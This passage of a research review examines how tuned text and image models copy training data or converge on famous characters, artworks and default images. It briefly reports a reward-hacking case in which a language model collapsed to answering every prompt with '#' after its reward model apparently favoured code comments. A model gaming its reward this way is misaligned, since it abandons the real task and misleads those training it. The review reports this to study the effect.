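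Tuning reduced unrequested copying in Tulu 3, but the model still recited well-known texts on request about as often as before. When Chen and colleagues asked for the opening of a public-domain book or poem by title, the base model reproduced it 26.5% of the time and the tuned model 28.0%.

These results also suggest that variety and copying can fall together. Olmo 3's Instruct line went through the same kinds of training stages as Tulu 3 and lost about two-thirds of its variety. But Chen and colleagues did not measure variety in Tulu 3, so the comparison relies on two different models.

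### Copies of the tuning data

Tuning can also make a model reproduce examples from its tuning data. Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, tested this on Gemini Nano-1, a small language model, using 6,554 artificial Python examples. They gave the model part of an example and compared its completion with the original. They counted an example as memorized if the two differed by no more than about 10% and a control model that had not trained on the example did not come as close.

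Direct fine-tuning on one group of examples led the model to memorize 17.6% of them. Training the reward model on the same group instead led the final model to memorize only 0.9%. A reward model passes on a single number for each output, which carries little information about the exact text of its training examples. The model also memorized fewer than 0.5% of the prompts from the reinforcement learning stage, even after 70 passes through them.

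Direct preference methods have no such bottleneck because they train the generator on the examples themselves. Two Gemma models trained with IPO, a method related to DPO, memorized 18.2% and 19.5% of the same group. The comparison with Gemini Nano-1 is not exact because the models differ. In a second group, which contained invented file paths with personal names, IPO led to only 0.6% memorization, so direct methods do not always cause high memorization.

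Of 319 examples that the model had memorized during fine-tuning, 43% to 47% still met Pappu and colleagues' strict criterion for memorization after reinforcement learning. They write that most such examples remain memorized, but these figures are slightly below half.

How often the model still reproduced the file paths after reinforcement learning depended on the penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model reproduced them in 54.8% of cases. After reinforcement learning, the rate was still 54.8% with a strong penalty, but it was 46.8% with a weaker one and 12.6% with the weakest. A weaker penalty lets the reward narrow the outputs further, yet the model copied less, presumably because the reward did not favor the old file paths.

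In a separate run with the weakest penalty, the language model answered every prompt with "#", the symbol that begins a comment in Python. Pappu and colleagues suspect that the reward model had learned to associate comments with high scores, since comments made up 40% to 50% of the lines in its examples. The language model lost all its variety by converging on a common feature, without reproducing a training example.

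Models usually learn famous works during pretraining, before any of these stages. For these works, whether memorized text survives later tuning therefore matters more than whether models memorize new tuning data. However, the memorized text that survived in these experiments came from fine-tuning, not pretraining.

### Preference tuning against copying

Preferences can also teach a model to avoid copying. Chen and colleagues call their method Paraphrase Preference Optimization, or ParaPO. It has four steps:

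1. Give the model the beginnings of a million web documents and select the 16,000 passages that it continues most accurately.
2. Have another language model paraphrase each passage.
3. Pair each paraphrase with its original, marking the paraphrase as preferred.
4. Train the model on these pairs with DPO.

In Llama 3.1 8B, this method reduced copying of book passages from about 16% to 1.6% and of web passages from 33.4% to 21.6%. The average 11-gram overlap in creative writing fell from 17.3% to 12.9%. Ordinary training on the paraphrases, without the rejected originals, barely affected web copying and did not reduce overlap in creative writing. The method was also weaker when it used randomly chosen passages instead of memorized ones, and book copying fell only to 12.6%. The benefit therefore came largely from contrasting memorized text with a paraphrase of it.

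But ParaPO also reduced recitation of requested books and poems from 26.5% to 1.5%. To avoid this, a variant of the method trained Tulu 3 with an instruction that either allowed or discouraged copying, reversed the preferences when copying was allowed, and mixed in ordinary preference data. With copying allowed, the model recited 27.5% of requested texts, almost the same as before ParaPO. With copying discouraged, it recited 10.5%, and its copying of web passages was 7.6% instead of 16.1%. The model had the same stored text in both cases, and the instruction changed how often it reproduced that text.

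ParaPO targets exact wording. Chen and colleagues note that it does not directly prevent a model from reusing characters, events or a recognizable style in new words.

### Copying under ordinary prompts

In everyday use, people rarely begin a prompt with a passage from the training data. Aerni and colleagues compared text from the web with chat models' answers to 3,696 ordinary requests for stories, essays, tutorials and other texts. On average, exact matches of at least 50 characters made up 7% to 15% of the output, depending on the model. When people wrote stories and explanations for the same prompts, the median share was zero.

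Factual and instructional writing had 3 to 10 times as much overlap as creative writing, and encyclopedia articles averaged over 27%. Half of the stories written from one large set of prompts had no match. In news articles about real events, overlap was almost twice as high for events that the models could have read about in training as for later ones. Shared journalistic phrases cannot easily explain that difference, so memorization probably contributed.

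The longest copies were mostly standard material. Aerni and colleagues examined the longest match from each of nine models and found that six contained code. One model reproduced 1,024 characters of code in a tutorial on setting up a web server, and another reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes. Some shorter matches were famous quotations, including a line from a film, and the models did not always attribute these quotations correctly.

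Temperature had a negligible effect on copying. At a temperature of 0, repeating a request should give nearly the same text every time, yet about as much of each answer matched the web as at 0.7.

An instruction that discouraged copying was more effective. For Llama 3.1 models, it lowered the average overlap from about 16% to about 6%. But models still occasionally produced matches of 600 to 700 characters, so the average can fall while rare, long copies remain. Other researchers have extracted large amounts of training text from tuned models with prompts designed for that purpose, so a model that copies little in ordinary use may still be able to reproduce the text.

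Aerni and colleagues tested only tuned models, so their results do not show whether tuning raised or lowered copying under these prompts.

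## Generic prompts and famous characters

Tests with famous characters closely resemble the situation in the original claim, but most start with a character and then look for a prompt that produces it.

### Prompting without the name

He et al. used 50 characters from 18 studios and subsidiaries, including Batman, Elsa, Pikachu and Mario. They generated one image for each character and scored the results by the number of characters GPT-4V detected. On 200 images, GPT-4V agreed with the majority verdict of six of the researchers 82.5% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 69% when the question named the character.

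The main tests used Playground v2.5, an open image model designed for aesthetic quality. It produced about 60% of the characters when given only their names, and about 48% when given descriptions of about 60 words that left out the names. Five well-chosen keywords did nearly as well as the descriptions, producing an average of 19.7 characters across three repeat runs, compared with 21.0 for the descriptions.

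He and colleagues call this "indirect anchoring", meaning that words other than the name lead the model to the character. To find these keywords, they first had GPT-4 list 50 words that described the character or were closely related to it. They then counted how many LAION captions contained both each word and the character's name, and kept the words with the highest counts. Counts from text-only collections mostly produced less effective keywords, probably because image models learn from captions.

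The two-word Mario prompt can be so effective because few captions are likely to suggest both words unless they are about Mario, even though neither word identifies him by itself. Wording also matters for descriptions. The researchers wrote 100 descriptions of each character and ranked them by their similarity to the character's name, as measured by the model's text encoder. The top-ranked descriptions produced at least 24 characters, compared with 16 for the bottom-ranked ones.

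These experiments show that a model can produce a famous character from a few common words, but not how often ordinary prompts have this effect, because the researchers looked for words associated with each character. There may be hundreds of prompts about plumbers, mice or princesses that produce no famous character for each one like "videogame, plumber" that does. Measuring the rate would require collecting prompts that people wrote for their own purposes and counting how many produce a famous character.

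He and colleagues mixed 200 ordinary prompts from an image-quality benchmark with 200 descriptions of copyrighted characters, to test whether a language model could tell the two kinds apart from the text. It was right about 95% of the time. The ordinary prompts would also have been suitable for counting the characters that an image model draws from them, but the researchers used them only for this test.

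### Comparing models

If aesthetic tuning made models favor famous characters, Playground v2.5 might produce more of them than other models. He et al. compared it with three other open image models, using the characters' names as prompts. In *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization*, Chiba-Okabe and Su (2024) later tested three of the four models on the same characters with a newer detector, GPT-4o. They also used prompts of about 50 words that described the characters without naming them. The table shows the average number of characters detected out of 50.

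| Model | Name, He and colleagues | Name, Chiba-Okabe and Su | Description, Chiba-Okabe and Su |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFloyd IF | 33.7 | not tested | not tested |
| SDXL | 33.0 | 41.3 | 13.3 |
| Playground v2.5 | 30.3 | 39.3 | 13.3 |
| PixArt-α | 24.7 | 28.0 | 13.7 |

Playground v2.5 does not stand out in either study, but this is weak evidence against an effect of tuning, because the models also differ in design and training data, and neither study includes an untuned version of Playground v2.5. In addition, a prompt that names Batman tests whether the model knows Batman and follows instructions, not whether it would draw him when asked for a man in a cape.

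The descriptions are a closer test because they leave out the character's name, and the three models gave nearly the same results with them. But the descriptions were detailed. The one for Captain America mentions a star-spangled uniform, a helmet with an "A" and a round red, white and blue shield.

The detector also affects the results. Playground v2.5 ran at a guidance scale of 3 with 50 steps in both studies, yet its score with names was 9 characters higher in the second study. That increase is more than three times the difference between Playground v2.5 and SDXL in the first study.

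### Rewriting and negative prompts

Developers can try to keep famous characters out of images by changing the prompt. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E uses prompt rewriting, in which a language model turns the user's request into a longer description that is supposed to avoid copyrighted characters. He et al. imitated this with GPT-4 and a version of DALL·E's instructions.

A negative prompt lists things that the image should not contain. It works through guidance. The program replaces the prediction without a prompt with a prediction for the negative prompt:

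guided prediction = negative prediction + s × (prediction with prompt − negative prediction)

Suppose the prediction for a pixel is 0.30 with the prompt and 0.20 without one. At a guidance scale of 3, ordinary guidance gives 0.20 + 3 × 0.10 = 0.50. If the prediction for the negative prompt "Mario" is 0.40, the result is 0.40 − 3 × 0.10 = 0.10, so guidance pushes the pixel in the opposite direction. Lift is now measured against images of Mario instead of images in general. Pictures of Mario are very common in that baseline, so guidance makes them less likely.

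The table shows the average number of characters that Playground v2.5 produced in three runs with each combination.

| Negative prompt | Character's name as prompt | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 14.3 |
| "Copyrighted character" | 30.3 | 17.3 |
| Character's name | 23.7 | 7.7 |
| Character's name and ten keywords | 20.7 | 4.3 |

Prompt rewriting alone cut the number of famous characters generated by about half. Rewritten prompts that still produced the character contained more of its five strongest LAION keywords (0.67 on average) than those that avoided it (0.39), so the rewriting sometimes replaced a name with words that led back to the same character. Adding the character's name and ten keywords as a negative prompt reduced the number to 4.3. The images still matched the general request, such as a cartoon mouse for Mickey Mouse, about as well as before.

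This is direct evidence that guidance can push a model away from a famous example. It also works when the user describes the character without naming it. Adding the character's name as a negative prompt to these descriptions reduced the average from 21.0 characters to 10.3. The general phrase "copyrighted character" had no such effect, presumably because it doesn't correspond to a particular appearance that guidance can push away from.

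When the prompt and the negative prompt are the same text, such as "Mario" in both places, the two predictions are equal and the result is the same as at a guidance scale of 1. This combination is therefore also an accidental test of guidance strength. If He and colleagues used identical text, guidance at a scale of 3 increased the number of named characters from 23.7 to 30.3. As with memorized captions in Stable Diffusion, most of the effect was already present without guidance. But these prompts named the characters, and some of the increase may come from clearer images that the detector recognized more easily.

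Negative prompts require the developer to know which character to exclude. *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (2025) describes a remedy, which is to add an instruction to be creative and not to infringe copyright. In one example, this led to a non-infringing image.

### When the most typical picture is Mario

Chiba-Okabe and Su took the opposite approach and deliberately chose typical images. Their method, genericization, generates several images for a prompt and keeps the one with the smallest average distance from the others. They reasoned that copyright law protects distinctive features more strongly than common ones, so the most typical image should be the safest.

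Genericization is also a simple test of the third link in the chain, whether the prototype coincides with a famous exemplar. Chiba-Okabe and Su prompted SDXL for a plump, mustachioed character in a red hat and shirt, blue overalls, brown shoes and white gloves. They generated 10,000 images in batches of 40 and kept the most typical image from each batch. The kept images were less likely to closely resemble Mario than images in the full set, and the five most Mario-like images were not among them. The same happened with Winnie the Pooh when the prompt was "a chubby, golden-yellow bear with a red shirt". For these prompts, convergence on the prototype led away from the famous character.

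By contrast, SDXL's images for the prompt "an Italian plumber" tended to resemble Mario, so a picture of Mario was closer to them, on average, than they were to one another. Adding details such as a red hat and blue overalls made the images less like Mario, even though he wears both. Choosing the most typical image for the short prompt could therefore make Mario more likely.

As with typicality bias, this can happen without the character being in a majority of the images, because the character's images are so similar to one another. Suppose a model makes ten images, and the distance is 0.1 between two Marios, 0.4 between two generic plumbers and 0.6 between a Mario and a generic plumber. If two of the ten are Mario, each Mario's average distance from the other nine images is 0.54 and each generic plumber's is 0.44, so the method chooses a generic plumber. If four are Mario, the averages are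 0.43 and 0.49, so it chooses Mario.

To deal with prompts like this, Chiba-Okabe and Su rewrote each prompt in 20 different ways and added a negative prompt, then chose the most typical of the 20 images. When the original prompts were characters' names, Playground v2.5 produced 3.3 characters on average with this method, compared with 6.7 with only rewriting and a negative prompt. When they were descriptions, it produced none in three runs, compared with 1.3. The varied rewriting may account for part of this improvement, because the two methods differed in both the number of prompts and the way of choosing an image.

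These results show that the third link depends on the prompt. A push toward typical images favors Mario only for prompts where he already dominates the model's outputs or forms their tightest cluster. The results don't predict exactly what guidance and preference tuning would do, because neither simply chooses the most typical of several outputs.

### Tests of newer models

Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, tested 14 image models in March 2026, including systems from Google, OpenAI and Amazon. Their 1,809 prompts covered 201 subjects: fictional characters, celebrities and company logos. On average, about 50% of prompts that named the subject produced a recognizable image of it, compared with 27% to 28% of prompts that didn't. Some commercial systems refused many requests, and the study counted each refusal as a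 failure to produce a recognizable image. Amazon's Titan Image G2 refused about half of all prompts, while the three open models refused none.

As in He and colleagues' study, a language model wrote the prompts by describing a subject the researchers had already chosen. One prompt for the Apple logo mentions a stylized fruit with a bite taken out of its left side and a technology company in California. Hoag and colleagues report that some celebrity descriptions were relatively generic, and celebrities were also the subjects the models produced least often. The generic descriptions may partly explain this, but Hoag and colleagues note that developers may also have removed celebrities from the training data or altered their faces in the output.

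The study also found that models produced recognizable images 1.7 times as often for better-known subjects as for less-known ones. Hoag and colleagues warn that this may be an overestimate, because their detector, a vision model, is probably also better at recognizing famous subjects.

False alarms are another problem. The detector classified 67.7% of the images in a test set correctly. Together with its other published scores, this implies that it flagged nearly half of the images that did not show the intended subject. Some of those images may have shown a different character or logo, so flagging them would have been correct. But an unknown share of the 27% to 28% could be mistakes. Testing the detector on images from ordinary prompts would have shown how often it finds famous subjects in unrelated images. *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?*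 (2025) reports a similar weakness in one detector. It found 90% of the Spider-Man images in a test set, but only 40% of the images it flagged as Spider-Man showed him.

A model can also generate famous characters when its training data contains no film stills or official artwork. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes recognizable images of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader and Iron Man from CommonCanvas-XL-C, a model trained only on photographs with Creative Commons licenses, which allow reuse. The paper includes training photographs of some of these characters, so the model may have learned them from pictures of costumes, toys or statues. This supports the idea that a model can assemble a character from many pictures rather than copy it from one.

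The eight published images used prompts that named the characters and guidance scales from 10 to 20, well above the common setting of 7.5. Because the prompt and the starting noise varied along with the scale, the images do not show whether strong guidance was necessary.

### Prompts in the lawsuits against Midjourney

The most widely publicized examples of generic prompts come from lawsuits against Midjourney, a commercial image generator. Disney and Universal sued the company in June 2025. Their complaint, which LowEndBox's *Midjourney Lawsuit* (2025) reproduces, presents 31 of the studios' own prompts with the resulting images. Thirty of the prompts name a character, a franchise or a studio, and the other, "Superhero fight scene", produced Spider-Man.

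The complaint adds eight prompts from a 2024 article by the AI researcher Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen, who tested version 6 of Midjourney. None of the eight names a character:

| Prompt, without technical settings | Characters in the image |
|---|---|
| "yellow 3d cartoon character with goggles and overalls" | Minions |
| "popular 90's animated cartoon with yellow skin" | The Simpsons |
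| "black armor with light sword, movie screencap" | Darth Vader and the Mandalorian |
| "man in robes with light sword, movie screen cap" | Luke Skywalker |
| "protocol droid from classic sci-fi movie" | R2-D2 and C-3PO |
| "popular movie screencap" | Iron Man |
| "screencap" | Spider-Man, Loki and Elsa |
| "animated toys" | Characters from *Toy Story* |

A request for a "popular movie screencap" is a request for something famous, because a screencap is a still from an existing film or program. A commentary from Georgetown Law nevertheless describes this short prompt and "animated toys" as exceptionally generic. Six of the eight prompts refer to a film, a screencap or a popular cartoon. The Minions prompt has no such words but describes the characters' distinctive clothes and color. The clearest examples of generic prompts leading to famous characters are therefore "animated toys" and the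 studios' own "Superhero fight scene".

Warner Bros. filed a similar complaint in September 2025. According to IPWatchdog's *Warner Bros. Complaint Alleges Midjourney's Copyright Infringement is 'Systematic' and 'Willful'* (2025), the complaint's examples include the prompt "classic comic book superhero battle", which produced the company's characters without naming them. Superheroes are an unusual category, however, because most of the best-known ones belong to a few companies. Even a model with no bias toward fame would probably draw familiar costumes often.

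The studios chose these examples to support their case, and the complaints do not include the rate at which famous characters appeared across all the prompts and images tried. An image could be typical of its prompt or the best result from many attempts. The examples also come from a finished commercial product, with no comparison images made at a different guidance scale or before tuning. They show that short prompts without names can produce famous characters in a widely used system, but not that sharpening is the cause.

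The court combined the two cases in November 2025, according to the docket in PacerMonitor's *Warner Bros Entertainment Inc et al v Midjourney, Inc*. Midjourney has since asked the court to narrow the claims, citing a Supreme Court ruling from March 2026 that limits when internet providers are liable for their users' infringement. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that the studios oppose the request, arguing that the ruling still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement.

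The parties were still exchanging evidence in the fall of 2026. On September 29, a magistrate judge approved a procedure for Midjourney to hand over the images and videos used to train versions 4 through 8, as PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026) reports. The data will go into cloud storage controlled by the studios' lawyers, who could then count how often a character appears and see which captions accompany it. Both are needed to explain why the prompt "animated toys" leads to *Toy Story*.

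## Famous artworks, default images and repeated generation

A famous painting or photograph, unlike a character such as Mario, has one original, so researchers can compare outputs with it. Two studies from 2025 did this. Other researchers have used ordinary or meaningless prompts to see what models draw by default.

### Iconic photographs

A picture's fame alone does not seem to give it influence over a model. In *The Iconicity of the Generated Image*, van Noord and Garcia (2025) tested 26 news photographs that people have republished for decades, including *Migrant Mother*, *Tank Man* and the raising of the flag on Iwo Jima. They found no obvious influence on the images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 3.5, although all 26 photographs occur in LAION-5B, the full LAION collection. They prompted each model with each photograph's name, with the name after "A photograph of", and with a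 description of its content, and generated 50 images per prompt.

The first analysis used data attribution, which estimates how much individual training pictures influenced an output. A detector compared the Stable Diffusion 3.5 images with the 26 icons and a million other pictures, and gave each picture a probability of having influenced them. Eight of the 26 icons reached the 1% threshold for images made from their names, 8 for images made with "A photograph of", and 18 for images made from descriptions. The Iwo Jima photograph scored 33% with its name alone. Alberto Korda's portrait of Che Guevara scored below 1% with its title, *Guerrillero heroico*, but 69% with a description that names Guevara.

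The detector seems to respond mainly to subject matter. Images generated from a description of Kevin Carter's photograph of a starving child and a vulture scored 21%, although they did not match the photograph's composition or look. The test also has no comparison group of ordinary photographs, so it cannot show whether fame gives a picture any advantage.

The second part of the study measured CLIP similarity, with the top results of a Google image search for comparison.

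| Images | Similarity to the icon, from name | Similarity to the icon, from description | Similarity to one another, from name | Similarity to one another, from description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.643 | 0.745 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.652 | 0.735 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Google image search | 0.762 | 0.754 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

The generated images resembled one another more than they resembled the famous photograph, so the models had converged on something other than that photograph. Prompts with the word "migrant" consistently failed to produce white people, although the mother in Dorothea Lange's photograph is white. Prompts with "tank" or "soldier" mostly produced pictures that looked like cartoons or video games. In these cases, the usual associations of a word influenced the output more than the famous picture did.

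CLIP compares content, so even the similarity of about 0.74 with descriptions does not establish copying. Van Noord and Garcia suspect that the way developers process data and train models weakens the icons' influence. Removing duplicates cannot fully explain this, because Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose developers had not removed them, came no closer to the icons when prompted with their names than version 3.5 did. The researchers used a guidance scale of 6 for version 1.4 and 7 for version 3.5, and did not vary either.

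Eight volunteers looked at one Stable Diffusion 3.5 image made from each name and one made from each description, and said whether they recognized the picture it was based on. They recognized it for 13% of the images made from names and 26% of those made from descriptions. Nobody recognized six of the icons from either image. These rates are rough, since the volunteers were all between 25 and 30 and may not have known every original.

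Some of the names could also be generic prompts. "Falling soldier", "burning monk" and "falling man" all scored below 1% for attribution. "A man on the moon" scored 9%, and 86% of the volunteers who saw that image recognized its source. Many pictures show falling soldiers, but nearly all photographs of people on the moon come from a few Apollo missions, so the typical picture of a man on the moon is almost the same as the famous one.

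### Artworks prompted by title

In *The Persistence of Cultural Memory*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2025) found much higher recognition for paintings, album covers, films and other works. They chose 767 works with articles in more than 20 language editions of Wikipedia, leaving out titles that contain a name, such as *Mona Lisa*. Of these, 374 were still images and 393 were films, series or animations. Five models each made ten images from every title, with no artist's name or other hint.

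The study scored recognition separately from visual reuse. Recognition is the share of the ten images whose CLIP similarity to the original exceeds 0.7. To measure reuse, the researchers divided each recognized image into 16 squares and counted those that closely matched any part of the original. A new picture of a prism and a rainbow can therefore evoke the cover of *The Dark Side of the Moon* with little reuse. On 1,000 image pairs, the recognition score matched the majority human rating 91% of the time, and the reuse score correlated at 0.71 with human ratings.

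| Model | Recognition of still works | Reuse in recognized images |
|---|---|---|
| Flux Schnell | 0.401 | 0.108 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.489 | 0.263 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.535 | 0.165 |
| SDXL | 0.572 | 0.254 |
| Imagen 4 | 0.623 | 0.281 |

Models that recognized more works did not always reuse more of them. Stable Diffusion 3 recognized more works than Stable Diffusion 2 but reused considerably less. Reuse also varied widely between works. Even for works that the models recognized more than 80% of the time, some outputs were close copies and others were new pictures with the same motif. For films and series, recognition ranged from 0.68 to 0.88, but that test was easier because the researchers compared each output with a set of pictures and kept the best match.

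The contrast with the iconic photographs comes partly from the use of different standards. Images made from the photographs' names had an average similarity of about 0.65, so many may have passed a threshold of 0.7. The works also differ in type and age. Photojournalism makes up only 3.3% of De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic's collection, and many of the paintings in it are centuries old, whereas the oldest of the 26 photographs dates from 1936.

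Age turned out to matter a great deal. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic calculated how strongly recognition of still works correlated with several of their properties:

| Property | Correlation with recognition |
|---|---|
| Year of creation | −0.63 |
| Distinctiveness of the title | 0.50 |
| Memorability of the image | 0.32 |
| Number of related training images | 0.16 |
| Number of Wikipedia language editions | −0.12 |

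Older works did better, perhaps because people have reproduced them more often. A title counted as distinctive if few captions in the training data resembled it. Of these measures, the number of Wikipedia editions comes closest to measuring fame, and its correlation was not statistically distinguishable from zero. But every work in the study was already famous, so fame could still matter when comparing a celebrated painting with an obscure one.

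The weak correlation with training images does not contradict the evidence on duplication either, because De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic removed near-copies of each work before counting. This left related pictures, such as those of mugs and posters. They also had to use a smaller LAION collection as a stand-in for the model's training data.

*The Kiss* shows how much the title matters. It occurs frequently in the training data, yet the model almost never produced it from its title. The same was true of the covers of the albums *A Night at the Opera* and *Wish You Were Here*. All three titles are ordinary phrases that suit many other pictures, so using them as prompts makes the famous picture only slightly more likely.

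### From titles to generic prompts

A title names one particular work, so a prompt that consists of a title is not generic. Few pictures other than Salvador Dalí's fit the words "The Persistence of Memory", so a model that produces melting clocks has probably done what the user wanted. The original claim is about a user who asks for a clock in a desert and gets Dalí anyway. The titles closest to generic prompts are ordinary phrases like "the kiss", and these are the ones that failed to produce the work.

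De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic also reworded the prompts. In one version, a language model replaced one word of the title with a synonym, turning "The Scream" into "The Shriek". In the other, a model described the picture without naming it, for example as a figure on a bridge clutching its face under a red and orange sky. Of the still works that a model had recognized from their titles, between 11.5% and 31.3% remained recognizable with the synonym and between 12.5% and 35.2% with the description, depending on the model. Those that remained recognizable showed less visual reuse.

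These descriptions are specific, because they list what is in the painting. If a detailed description of *The Scream* often fails to produce it, a generic prompt like "a person on a bridge" is unlikely to produce it more often.

An older experiment changed the wording in smaller steps. In *Memory Triggers*, Naseh, Roh and Houmansadr (2023) gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 a series of prompts related to paintings by Vincent van Gogh and generated 500 images for each. The table shows the percentage of images whose CLIP similarity to the original painting passed a threshold.

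| Prompt | *The Starry Night* | Almond blossoms | Sunflowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords, including "Van Gogh" | 64.6% | 87.2% | 83.4% |
| Short related sentence | 56.8% | 93.0% | 53.2% |
| Long related sentence | 41.4% | 90.4% | 42.4% |
| Different scene with the same keywords | 18.6% | 37.0% | 25.8% |
| Sentence without "Van Gogh" | 35.6% | 5.4% | not tested |

The researchers set a different threshold for each painting, so the columns can't be compared with one another. Within each column, similarity generally falls, though unevenly, as the wording moves away from the usual caption. The prompt "Under this starry night, my rubber wader plotted world domination" produced more images resembling the painting than a prompt about robots painting Van Gogh masterpieces. The first prompt leaves out the artist but keeps "starry night", which is nearly the painting's full title.

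Naseh and colleagues looked for an explanation in the captions. About 52% of LAION pictures with both "almond" and "blossoming" in their captions belonged to groups of Van Gogh images. Only 2% of those with "sunflowers" did, which may be why the model needs his name to reproduce his sunflowers. But caption counts do not fully predict the output. Only 5.4% of the images generated from the almond prompt without his name were similar to his, probably in part because the prompt was for digital art showing the tree's life cycle.

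The series supports a limited version of the claim. A common phrase can make a model reproduce a famous painting if that painting dominates the images captioned with the phrase. Most everyday nouns, such as "sunflowers", have no such dominant painting.

### Default features

When a generic prompt leaves a detail open, models often fill it in the same way each time. In *GRADE*, Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024) measured this for 12 image models and 100 everyday things, such as cookies and suitcases. A language model listed properties that could vary, such as a cookie's shape, and then identified each property in the images. The score is the entropy of the answers, rescaled to run from 0 (every cookie has the same shape) to 1 (all the listed shapes are equally common).

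Average scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. Depending on the model, 39% to 56% of the properties had a default, meaning one answer accounted for at least 80% of the images. In one case, 98% of the cookies were round.

Most cookies in photographs are round, so a model could generate round cookies by default without any sharpening. Rassin and colleagues therefore collected LAION captions that mention an object without specifying the property being studied. They compared how varied the original pictures were with how varied generated images were, both for the same captions and for new prompts.

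| Model | Training pictures | Images from LAION captions | Images from new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

With LAION captions, the models were about as varied as their training data. The proportions were also similar, and changing the property in 10% to 13% of the generated images would have made them match those in the training data. With new prompts, the mismatch was 17% to 18%, and the first two models became slightly less varied.

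This is evidence against a large effect of guidance on such properties. Rassin and colleagues ran the models at default settings in their main tests, and probably did the same here. For Stable Diffusion, those settings include guidance. The result is compatible with Marwood and colleagues' finding that guidance narrows the images for each class, because a model can keep the right mix of round and square cookies while giving them all the same lighting. The scores also combine images from many captions, and differences between captions can hide repetition within each one. For example, Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.64 over several prompts for the same object but only 0.53 on single prompts.

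Newer models had stronger defaults. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev scored 0.47, and FLUX.1-dev nearly always drew a princess at a children's party as a white girl or woman in a dress and tiara. Tuning may have contributed, but these models are also larger, learned from different data and follow prompts more reliably. Rassin and colleagues did not compare the models' outputs with the images they were trained on.

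Some default details appear more often in generated images than in the training data. Naseh and colleagues found an American flag in about 10% of a sample of LAION pictures captioned with the word "astronaut". A version of Stable Diffusion that they had fine-tuned on Midjourney images put the flag in 24% of its images of a child astronaut riding a dog, 63.4% of those of a Chinese astronaut and 97.8% of those of an astronaut in a Russian spacesuit. The fine-tuning may have made the flag more frequent. Basic training could also have contributed, since it can by itself cause a model to overproduce common features.

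Recent systems show the same tendency with abstract words. In *ACVA-Bench*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) gave six models 150 Chinese words for abstract concepts, one at a time, and generated three images for each word. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 expressed the concept adequately in 90.4% of its images, the highest rate of the six, but its images were also the least varied. For 112 of the words, they fell below the median for all models in both visual variety and variety of central metaphors. Marriage was repeatedly shown as wedding rings and hearts, and freedom as a bird in flight.

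The most accurate models were generally the least varied, partly because a model that misunderstands a word can produce three unrelated pictures. Three images per word is also too few to measure how dominant a symbol is. But the symbols are clear examples of prototypes. A wedding ring, for example, is a conventional sign for marriage and doesn't come from a famous work.

The choice of properties affects all such scores. According to *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025), people do no better than chance at judging which images are more varied unless told which attribute to consider.

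### Default images

Sometimes a whole picture recurs across unrelated prompts. For *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026) gave Midjourney 130 prompts that it probably could not interpret, including invented names, misspelled words, web addresses and words in Finnish and Tagalog. They found ten recurring images, one of which showed a woman with a bird in place of a hat.

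Simonen and colleagues used the same starting noise for every prompt, which made repetition more likely. When they changed the noise, the same prompt gave a different picture that shared only some of the motifs. To look for default images in ordinary use, they then collected about 758,000 images that Midjourney users had made from short prompts. They found 4,715 groups of similar images with dissimilar prompts, making up just under 5% of the collection. They warn that this share is not an estimate of how common default images are, because it depends on their filters. None of the ten images from the first experiment appeared in the collection.

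The recurring motifs included portraits of women, elaborate cityscapes, towns on floating islands and a person climbing an endless staircase. Some recall the style of painters such as Hieronymus Bosch or Caspar David Friedrich, but the researchers describe them as blends of many references and do not trace any to a single source. They did not have access to Midjourney's training data, so they could not search it.

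Midjourney and similar models produce default images when they have no strong association with the words in a prompt. If models generally fell back on famous works, one would expect to see those works in default images. A single familiar word can be enough to produce a famous subject instead. Simonen and colleagues note that even "donald" can make Midjourney draw Donald Trump in many different contexts. He appears because the model strongly associates the word with him, so the result is not a default image.

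### Repeated generation

Small tendencies can become much more visible when a model's output becomes its next input. Arend Hintze, Frida Proschinger Åström and Jory Schossau tested this in a study in the journal *Patterns*. The publisher's press release, which accompanies a summary by Milton, in *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer*, explains the procedure:

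1. SDXL makes an image from one of 100 varied prompts.
2. LLaVA, a language model that can interpret images, describes it.
3. SDXL makes a new image from that description alone.
4. The two models repeat the exchange 100 times.

One prompt was about a prime minister trying to sell a fragile peace deal. The first image showed a man in a suit against newsprint, the 34th showed a classical library, and the last showed a luxurious sitting room with red sofas. Across all the prompts, the final images fell into 12 themes, including Gothic cathedrals, natural landscapes, sports, urban night scenes and stormy lighthouses. The researchers also saw convergence when they tried four different image generators and four different describing models, used longer prompts, or increased the randomness.

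Alternating between images and captions loses information repeatedly, unlike generating an image from a single prompt. Elgammal (2026), in *‘Visual elevator music’*, points out that every caption omits details of the image and every image omits details of the caption, whether a person or a machine makes them. Suppose a detail has a 90% chance of surviving each round. It then has a 35% chance of surviving ten rounds, but less than a 0.003% chance of surviving 100. The image model fills each gap with something plausible, and the next caption describes that addition as part of the scene.

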